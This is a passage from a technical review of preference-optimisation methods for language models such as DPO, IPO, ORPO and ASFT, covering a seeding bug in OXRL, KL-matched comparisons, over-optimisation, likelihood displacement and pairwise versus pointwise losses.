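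The cause was the order of the training data. PyTorch's DistributedSampler shuffles the examples and divides them among the processors. All processors must use the same shuffled order, so the sampler uses a seed of 0 unless the programmer supplies another number. OXRL didn't pass the training seed to the sampler, so every run of an algorithm processed the same examples in the same order. The runs also started from the same pretrained weights and therefore made the same updates. The sampler worked as designed and the fault was in OXRL, although Li calls it a bug in PyTorch.

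A standard deviation of zero makes even a tiny difference between two algorithms appear certain. After correcting the code, Li retrained five algorithms with three seeds each. The table shows their GSM8K accuracy in per cent, with sample standard deviations, which divide by $k-1$. Li divided by $k$, which makes the published values about 18% smaller.

| Algorithm | Before the correction | Three runs after it | Average | Standard deviation |
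|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

The order of the averages is the same as before, but DPO and SimPO each scored higher originally than in any of their three new runs. KTO's worst run scored below two of DPO's three runs, so an experiment with one seed could have ranked DPO above KTO. Li describes IPO as the most stable method, but three runs give only a rough idea of stability, and a 95% interval for IPO's true standard deviation is about 0.1 to 1.7 points.

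The corrected results for the 3-billion-parameter model are less convincing. DPO scored 16.45% with one seed and 12.43% with another, which suggests large seed variation. But DPO's 16.45% and SimPO's 6.90% are identical to their scores before the correction, whereas every score changed at 1.5 billion parameters. The identical scores may therefore come from the old runs or from runs in which the correction had no effect.

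The 100 runs in the 20-variant experiment raise a similar problem. Li reports that 12 of the variants ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. Yet the GSM8K scores of all 20 variants differ across seeds, with standard deviations from 0.60 to 5.13 points. The models in this test always choose the most probable next token, so identical models should give identical answers. Some of the reported variation may therefore come from something other than the training seed, and the significance tests for the 20 variants depend on that variation.

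## Comparing at equal distance from the reference policy

A variant that beats DPO in a results table may have a better loss function, or training may only have moved it further from the reference policy. A lower β, a higher learning rate and a longer run all tend to increase this distance, which usually raises the win rate up to a point. Benchmark scores don't measure the distance, but researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring each model's KL divergence from the reference policy.

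### Plotting quality against KL divergence

The usual method is to train each algorithm at several values of β and plot every model's win rate against its KL divergence. In this invented example, two algorithms share four values of β:

| β | A: KL | A: win rate | B: KL | B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 46% | 11 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55% | 26 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 60% | 48 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 54% | 110 | 43% |

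At β = 0.1, B beats A by 3 points, but it has moved more than twice as far from the reference policy. At a KL of about 10, A leads by 3 points, and at about 25 it leads by 2. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well with less KL. Every frontier model here comes from A, but A's model at β = 0.01 is not on the frontier because β = 0.05 gives a better model at less than half the KL.

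Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly, since it is an average over every response the model could write. Researchers instead sample responses $y_i$ from the trained model, score each one under both models, and average the log-ratios:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)\Big], \qquad y_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

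Four responses with log-ratios of 14, 9, 11 and −2 give an average of 8, which is the estimate of the KL. A single log-ratio can be negative, although the true KL cannot. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 15, then 256 responses give a standard error of about 0.9. The responses must be sampled from the trained model at temperature 1. Averaging the log-ratios of the chosen responses in the dataset does not estimate this KL.

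KL adds up over tokens, so answer length affects it. A model that diverges by 0.05 per token has a KL of 10 on 200-token answers and 20 on 400-token answers. Many plots use √KL because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the parameter change, so its square root behaves more like a distance.

Best-of-N sampling is a useful benchmark on such a plot. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a bound on its KL of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.9 for N = 128. If the selector and the judge agree perfectly and there are no ties, the selected response beats a fresh sample from the reference policy with probability $N/(N+1)$, which is 94% for N = 16 and 99% for N = 128. Large gains are possible in principle at a very small KL, though best-of-N has to generate N responses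 to every prompt.

Comparing algorithms at equal KL has limits. Moving away from the reference policy isn't harmful in itself, and a model can build up KL just by changing its formatting or opening phrase. KL measured on one set of prompts is also a poor guide to how much the model changed on others. A developer who only wants the best assistant may care more about each algorithm's peak win rate. A plot of win rate against KL shows that peak as well as the comparison at equal KL. A single score doesn't show how far the model moved or whether it was already past its peak.

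### Over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC

Over-optimisation means that a model keeps improving on its training objective while the quality of its output falls. Researchers first studied it in RLHF, where a policy can exploit the errors of a reward model. Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in them.

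They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit TL;DR summaries. They put each size through SFT and then one epoch of DPO, IPO or SLiC (a hinge loss on log-ratios) at each of seven values of β, producing 63 final models. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones. They also tested four intermediate checkpoints from each run.

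For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. At low values of β, most of the 6.9B runs reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch, then declined while KL kept rising. The model hadn't yet seen any pair twice, so repeated data can't be the cause. Testing only the final checkpoint can therefore mean comparing one algorithm near its peak with another well past it.

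The 1B model reached much higher KL values than the larger models at the same settings. It also won fewer comparisons, and its win rate began to decline almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO ended with a lower KL than either at the same β, and its win rate showed little or no decline at 6.9B.

IPO's lower KL at equal β is weak evidence that it is a better loss, because β sets a target margin in IPO and a slope in DPO. A DPO user can also reduce KL by raising β. Stronger evidence is that IPO shows no decline at 6.9B, which fits its design, since the loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches a fixed target. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the experiment supports the overall hump much better than any small gap between losses at equal KL. Tang and colleagues had earlier found similar trade-offs for different link functions once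 each had its own β, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later measured frontiers for a wider set of losses.

The researchers fitted their win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, which is 7.4 times the KL. If $a/b = 2.5$, the peak is at a KL of 20 and the curve is back to zero at 148. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve more than they support this particular equation. The formula also gives a win rate of zero at the reference policy, although an SFT model wins some comparisons.

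Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ordered correctly had a clear relationship with win rate, so neither was a useful warning that win rate would decline. Correcting the loss for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Why the loss permits it, and what later work found

A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a margin loss constrains only the difference between two of them. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The dataset contains two judgements, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally probable. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% satisfy this, but in the limit so do 0%, 0% and 100%, which put all the probability on a response that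 nobody judged. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the KL penalty built into these losses fails to prevent this. Near the start of training, when the raw margin $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

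$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The second term widens the margin, and the third penalizes large margins. If the pairs come from the current policy, the third term's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a true KL penalty. In offline training, the pairs come from an older model, so the third term restrains the policy only on responses that the older model would have written. The further the policy moves, the less the third term resembles a KL penalty.

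Nguyen and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. They used the same reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results, so disagreement between labeller and judge can't explain a decline. At β = 0.01, DPO still over-optimised, peaking after 30–40% of the data and then declining. Versions with an added SFT term or a length correction also over-optimised. Only χPO and the researchers' own method avoided the decline. χPO penalises large departures from the reference policy more heavily than DPO does.

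Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by $\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$, capped at a maximum. As the model drifts away from the training responses, these weights shrink and learning slows, which acts like early stopping. With low regularisation, the KL settled at about 30 (√KL ≈ 5.5). The paper's printed formula for the cap takes the larger of the weight and the threshold, which would set a minimum on the weights. To match the paper's description, it should take the smaller.

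At the more usual β of 0.05, IS-DPO's gains over DPO were modest. On HH dialogues, its win rate against the chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4 over three seeds, was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.3% and DPO 5.8%, too close to tell apart, while χPO scored 6.9%. Much of IS-DPO's advantage therefore depends on β being set too low.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common across direct alignment algorithms. It compares frontiers on HH at β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The variant it proposes, ε-DPO, reached a higher peak than DPO and used KL more efficiently than TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training.

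Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which online algorithms, which train on fresh responses, also over-optimised, though they achieved better results than offline ones at the same KL. Comparing an offline and an online method at only one KL value could miss most of that difference.

### When the chosen response becomes less probable

Likelihood displacement is a drop in the probability of the training responses. The chosen response becomes less probable even though the training loss falls and the margin grows. The following example compares two outcomes for one prompt, with all unjudged responses grouped together. The ratio of the chosen to the rejected probability is the same in both outcomes.

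| | Start | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Rejected response | 30% | 3% | 1% |
| All other responses | 30% | 37% | 79% |
| Raw margin $\rho$ | 0 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| IPO loss, target 5 | 25 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DPO loss plus 0.1 × imitation loss | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The DPO and IPO losses are the same for both outcomes. Adding an imitation term makes the combined loss lower for the first outcome, but the combined loss for the second is still lower than at the start.

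It may seem odd that training can lower the chosen response's probability when every DPO update includes a push to raise it. The reason is that both responses share the model's parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

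With $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the chosen response's change is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected response's change is $2 - 5 = -3$, so the margin grows by 2 while both responses lose probability. The danger is greatest when the two gradients point the same way and the rejected one is larger.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. After brief SFT, OLMo-1B was trained with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This is possible because subtracting two similar directions in the model's representation can leave a direction unrelated or opposite to both. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 0.96 to 0.27, but the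 words that gained were harmless variants such as "yes".

For longer responses, the researchers derived a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). It has the same form as the expression above, but with the sign reversed and the model's internal representations of the two responses in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a measure proposed earlier, did not predict these changes.

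Their main experiment concerned safety. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to each prompt taken from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Refusals counted as better than compliance, and a small reward model broke ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Although the training was meant only to increase refusals, DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts.

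This is strong evidence that displacement can do serious damage, but the data were unusually favourable to it. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where many good answers exist. It is riskier in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses to a problem are correct, so probability that leaves the chosen answer is less likely to reach another correct one.

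A drop in the probability of chosen responses is not a fault by itself. If SFT used the chosen responses, they resemble samples from the reference policy, so their average log-ratio is approximately minus the KL divergence, with the expectation taken under the reference policy. That quantity starts at zero and can only fall from there as the model moves away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against it and again found that win rate first rose and then declined as the quantity fell.

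*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports a compatible result from training larger models, Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. A higher likelihood for chosen responses did not reliably go with a higher win probability, and very large margins came with worse output, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. Models with higher likelihoods recalled facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihoods produced more varied output. The researchers suggest tracking the ten most probable next tokens, because a drop in their combined probability, or a fall in their entropy after a rise, probably means diversity has gone too far.

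### Exposed losses and proposed remedies

Losses that depend only on a margin are the most prone to lowering the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues' theory covers DPO, IPO, the hinge loss and the rest of the GPO family, and their experiments with IPO gave similar results to those with DPO. SimPO also trains on a margin, although its division by length should reduce the influence of long rejected responses. Razin and colleagues left KTO and ORPO to future work. In theory, both are less prone to the problem, because KTO has a separate term that rewards raising the probability of good responses and ORPO has an imitation term. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that three less common objectives, DIL, DDRO and BPO, avoided the problem more often.

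Remedies change either the loss or the data. The simplest is to add an imitation term to the loss, as Llama's developers did, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. In the refusal experiment this prevented the collapse, but filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an imitation term did not stop the decline from over-optimisation at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.05 it lowered the GPT-4 win rate on HH from 71.1% to 66.5%.

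*SLIME* (2026) combines an imitation term with a penalty on extremely low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens, since a rejected answer often contains correct grammar and reasoning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence. It proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if its minimum is at $t \geq 1$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its original probability. The usual KL function, $t\log t$, fails this condition because its minimum is at 0.37. The paper doesn't establish whether meeting the condition is enough, and its theory covers the optimum but not how the model changes during training. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks and was more robust to over-optimisation.

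Discarding similar pairs also discards information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and changes how the model trains on them. Its method, MixDPO, beat DPO with an imitation term on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. As with most of these remedies, the evidence comes from the inventors' own comparison.

Papers also use the word displacement loosely. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, reports that DPO drove the chosen reward down to about +2 and the rejected reward to −25. Because the chosen reward was still positive, the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference policy. Their probability had fallen from an earlier peak, which isn't displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

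### A comparison inside the trained models

Two models can score equally and still differ internally. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences after training three small instruction-tuned models with six algorithms. They trained on UltraFeedback with LoRA, which updates small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. GPT-5.4-mini judged the models' answers to MT-Bench.

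The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish chosen from rejected responses using the model's internal activations. The table gives MT-Bench scores, followed by the probe accuracy at the best layer.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 / 76.6% | 6.33 / 84.4% | 7.35 / 89.0% |
| DPO | 4.70 / 76.7% | 6.45 / 80.3% | 7.39 / 84.7% |
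| KTO | 4.70 / 92.2% | 6.31 / 95.8% | 7.28 / 97.0% |
| SimPO | 4.59 / 76.6% | 6.62 / 84.6% | 7.33 / 89.1% |
| ORPO | 4.70 / 76.9% | 2.12 / 78.6% | 5.41 / 85.4% |
| PPO | 4.94 / 76.6% | 6.23 / 84.7% | 7.37 / 89.0% |
| GRPO | 4.69 / 81.8% | 6.36 / 94.6% | 7.35 / 94.8% |

Only ORPO changed a model's MT-Bench score by more than 0.3 points. The probe results varied much more between algorithms. KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the activations, DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen, and SimPO and PPO left them almost unchanged.

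Sinha and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a small number of active features, and crosscoders, which match features between two models. They report that DPO rotated features that the original and trained models shared, whereas ORPO weakened them. The effects varied between models. ORPO reduced the activity of a selected feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

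These internal differences are hard to attribute to the loss functions because the study doesn't report KL. SimPO and PPO may preserve a model's internal structure, or they may have moved the model less far from the reference policy. The probes may also have used different data. Sinha and colleagues took the probe pairs from the "corresponding" UltraFeedback split, and KTO trained on a version of the dataset with separate good and bad examples. If its probe used that version too, easier pairs could account for some of its high accuracy. KTO had the most accurate probe for every model but never the highest MT-Bench score, so better probe accuracy did not bring better answers.

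ORPO's score on Llama fell from 6.33 to 2.12, the most striking result. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times that of DPO, KTO and SimPO. All four used an effective batch size of 32 and trained for one epoch. Because each algorithm had only one configuration, the comparison can't show that ORPO would do worse than DPO at an equal distance from the starting model.

The learning rate may not explain the collapse either. Rates around 10⁻⁴ are common with LoRA, so 5 × 10⁻⁶ is not high, and SmolLM's score changed little at the same setting. The loss also doesn't look inherently destructive, since Meng and colleagues trained a larger Llama-3 chat model with ORPO and obtained a working assistant. The probe results don't help much, because DPO's and ORPO's probes differ by less than 2 points on Llama, while their MT-Bench scores differ by more than 4.

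The Llama model scored 3.1 or less in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay, which suggests broken output more than the loss of a particular skill. The training text may have marked the start or end of responses incorrectly. ORPO's imitation term would teach the model this mistake directly, while in DPO much of its effect would cancel between the chosen and rejected responses. Reading some of the failed answers would test this. Training ORPO and DPO at both learning rates, and reporting the KL of all four models, would show how much of the gap comes from the settings.

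## Pairwise and pointwise losses under one training protocol

Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, while pointwise losses push each score up or down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the same SFT model each time, trained with four losses of each kind, and tuned all eight. On an 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss had a higher win rate than every pointwise one, and the choice of score mattered much less.

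### Eight algorithms from one starting point

The main experiments used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each went through one epoch of SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations and then one epoch of preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The main benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The researchers also trained the 3B model on Reddit TL;DR, an easier task, and had GPT-4o compare 500 of its summaries with reference summaries. They repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with Mistral 7B and trained Qwen2.5 7B and 14B for mathematics.

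The table shows the search on the 8B model. For every algorithm except SimPO, the search combined each β with four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

| Algorithm | Type | Score | β range | Runs | Best learning rate | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio | 0.001–0.1 | 24 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio | 0.0007–0.1 | 24 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Average log-probability | 0.05–5 | 7 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
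| ORPO | Pairwise | Log-odds | 0.05–2 | 24 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 0.001–0.2 | 28 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 0.0001–0.05 | 36 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 0.00005–0.003 | 24 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Log-odds | 0.05–2 | 24 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |

DPO's best β is about a thirtieth of the usual 0.1, and lower than any value that Ahrabian and colleagues or Liao and colleagues tried.

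The pointwise losses had 112 runs and the pairwise losses had 79, so the pointwise losses had more chances to score well by luck. SimPO had the fewest runs because the researchers relied on earlier tuning by Meng and colleagues, so they tried only one learning rate and kept γ at half of β.

The learning-rate range is a weakness because five of the eight algorithms did best at one end of it. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate in the grid, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at the lowest. A wider search might have raised their scores, but these results don't show which group would have gained more.

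### One training stage or two

ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage. Because imitation appears twice in both losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then trained on the preference term alone.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B using only UltraFeedback, with the chosen responses as the SFT data. The last three columns are percentages.

| Starting model | Training | Imitation term | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
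|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | – | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO | Yes | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT | ORPO | Yes | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ORPO | No | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Base | ASFT | Yes | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ASFT | Yes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ASFT | No | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | No | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Splitting the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, level with DPO's. ASFT gained only 1.9 points.

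Running SFT first produced this gain only when the researchers also removed the imitation term. When they kept the term, ORPO scored 13.4%, slightly less than it had from the base model. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues added an imitation term to SimPO, its win rate fell but its GSM8K accuracy rose. One-stage training might therefore look better on a mathematics test, which this experiment did not include.

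One-stage ORPO may also have had room to improve, because its best learning rate and its best weight for the preference term, 1, were the largest values tried. The search covered three learning rates, four weights, and one or two epochs.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested how much SFT the two-stage approach needs. They trained seven SFT models on different fractions of UltraChat, from 1% to 100%, then applied each algorithm to all seven and to the base model. With 5–10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, most algorithms reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. Increasing the data from 3% to 5% more than doubled the score. No algorithm did as well from the base model as it did after full SFT.

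The jump between 3% and 5% is surprisingly large for about 4,000 extra conversations. With batches of 128, the extra data raises the number of updates from about 49 to 81, so the smaller run may have ended before the model had learned the format of a conversation. A longer run on the same 3% would test this. The base model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers reused settings they had tuned on the full SFT model. In the one-stage experiment, they had tried learning rates about ten times as high for the base model.

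### A β for ORPO and ASFT

The β that Gorbatovski and colleagues added to ORPO and ASFT multiplies the log-odds $o$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma(\beta o_w - \beta o_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma(\beta o_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$$

Setting β to 1 gives the original preference terms. Some software also calls the weight on the preference term beta, but that is a different parameter.

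At 8B, tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT, compared with the best learning rate at β = 1. On TL;DR, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, from about 44% to 87.2%. ASFT would therefore have looked like a poor algorithm if only the original version had been tested.

Some of these gains come from choosing the best of more runs. If β had no effect and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 24 runs would still beat the best of 4 by about 0.9 points. That could account for about a quarter of ORPO's gain at 8B but very little of ASFT's.

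In a May 2025 abstract, Gorbatovski and colleagues report a different figure for ORPO, a gain of 13.45 points from introducing and tuning β. This equals the difference between tuned two-stage ORPO (28.25%) and one-stage ORPO (14.8%). If the figure comes from that comparison, it also includes the effects of the separate SFT stage, the missing imitation term and the UltraChat data. The 3.46 points are the better estimate of what β contributes.

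### Results on summaries, conversation and mathematics

On TL;DR, seven of the eight algorithms won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. The SFT model won 35.6%. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, had the highest score, but with 500 summaries the standard error of a score near 91% is 1.3 points, so the differences among the top seven are too small to rank them reliably.

The algorithms differed far more on conversational benchmarks at the 8B scale. The table gives each algorithm's best result, with standard errors in brackets for the two AlpacaEval 2 measures. A newer judge, Kimi K2.5, scored the MT-Bench answers.

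| Algorithm | Type | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.27 (0.54) | 5.44 (0.70) | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 (0.77) | 23.69 (1.25) | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 (0.83) | 24.43 (1.26) | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 (0.77) | 25.62 (1.29) | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 (0.71) | 28.59 (1.33) | 20.9 | 5.52 |
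| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 (0.76) | 19.03 (1.18) | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 (0.80) | 18.67 (1.17) | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 (0.82) | 18.85 (1.18) | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 (0.79) | 16.34 (1.13) | 13.5 | 4.96 |

The lowest pairwise result is above the highest pointwise result in every column. The most informative comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, which both use log-odds as the score but have the highest and lowest length-controlled win rates, 7.43 points apart. If the choice of score were the main influence, their win rates should have been close.

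The pairwise losses' length-controlled scores are too close to rank. The researchers conclude that after tuning, no algorithm does better than DPO. That fits the length-controlled scores, but ORPO's raw win rate is 4.9 points above DPO's, or 2.7 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent.

Among the 8B models, the pairwise losses also had higher length-controlled win rates at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The KL values are approximate because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.9 from only the 40 most probable tokens. The result is still evidence that the pairwise losses' advantage did not come only from moving the model further from the SFT model.

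At 3B, results were mixed. Length-controlled win rates ranged from 10.3% to 11.4%, with overlap between the pairwise and pointwise losses. The pairwise losses all ranked higher on Arena-Hard, but only by 1.4 points on average. Plots of win rate against KL showed no clear separation between the two groups, either in conversation or on TL;DR. On Mistral 7B, the pairwise losses again performed better.

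The researchers also plotted each run's win rate against its learning rate divided by β. Each algorithm's curve had a similar shape for the 3B and 8B models. Models trained with log-ratio losses were less likely to lose quality at unsuitable settings, probably because the reference policy constrains them, but their best scores were no higher.

For mathematics, they scored each Qwen model by its average accuracy over several sampled answers per problem. At 14B, all four pairwise losses had a higher overall average than the pointwise ones. The difference depends strongly on the test, as the group averages show (in per cent):

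| Test | Pairwise average | Pointwise average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.66 | 86.39 | 0.27 |
| MATH500 | 54.59 | 50.81 | 3.78 |
| AMC23 | 27.60 | 24.47 | 3.13 |
| Minerva | 21.94 | 20.56 | 1.38 |
| AIME24 | 2.14 | 2.02 | 0.12 |
| AIME25 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

Pairwise losses have the largest advantage over pointwise losses on tests of moderate difficulty. The gap nearly disappears on GSM8K, where the pointwise Cal-DPO scored highest, and on the AIME competition problems, which the models almost never solved. Algorithms can differ less in score when a test is very easy or very hard for a model, so this pattern alone doesn't show why pairwise losses do better.

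### The prompt-bias explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt bias, the average score of the responses to a prompt. Suppose a model scores the chosen and rejected responses at 3 and 2 for one prompt, and at −2 and −3 for another. The prompt biases are 2.5 and −2.5, but the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one in both pairs.

With β = 1, the ORPO loss is 0.31 on each pair. The ASFT loss is 2.18 on each, because one of the two responses is on the wrong side of zero. If training moved both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, it would remove the prompt bias without improving the ranking. The ASFT loss would fall to 0.95, while the ORPO loss would stay at 0.31.

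The general argument starts by adding the same small amount $\varepsilon$ to both scores. A pairwise loss is a function of $r_w - r_l$, so it doesn't change. Its slopes with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, and they sum to zero for every prompt. In a pointwise loss, the slopes come from two separate functions and generally don't cancel. For ASFT at β = 1, their sum is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l} = \sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

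which is 0.83 for the pair scored 3 and 2. A positive sum means that lowering both scores together reduces the loss.

The last step concerns capacity, or how complicated a function the model can learn. To remove prompt bias, the model must learn a different correction for each kind of prompt. If its capacity is limited, this leaves less for telling good responses from bad ones. A very capable model can do both, so the difference should vanish when the task is easy for the model. The researchers also expect little difference on very hard tasks.

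Cal-DPO makes the idea unusually clear, because its two squared terms rearrange exactly into

$$\Big(h_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(h_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_w + h_l\big)^2$$

The first part on the right is an IPO loss with a target margin of $1/\beta$. The second depends only on the sum of the log-ratios and penalises any shift that the two responses share. Training with different weights on the second part would test whether it causes the lower scores.

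The theory proves the slopes, which show that a pointwise loss rewards a shared shift, but it doesn't prove that a language model with billions of parameters has to give up ranking ability to make that shift.

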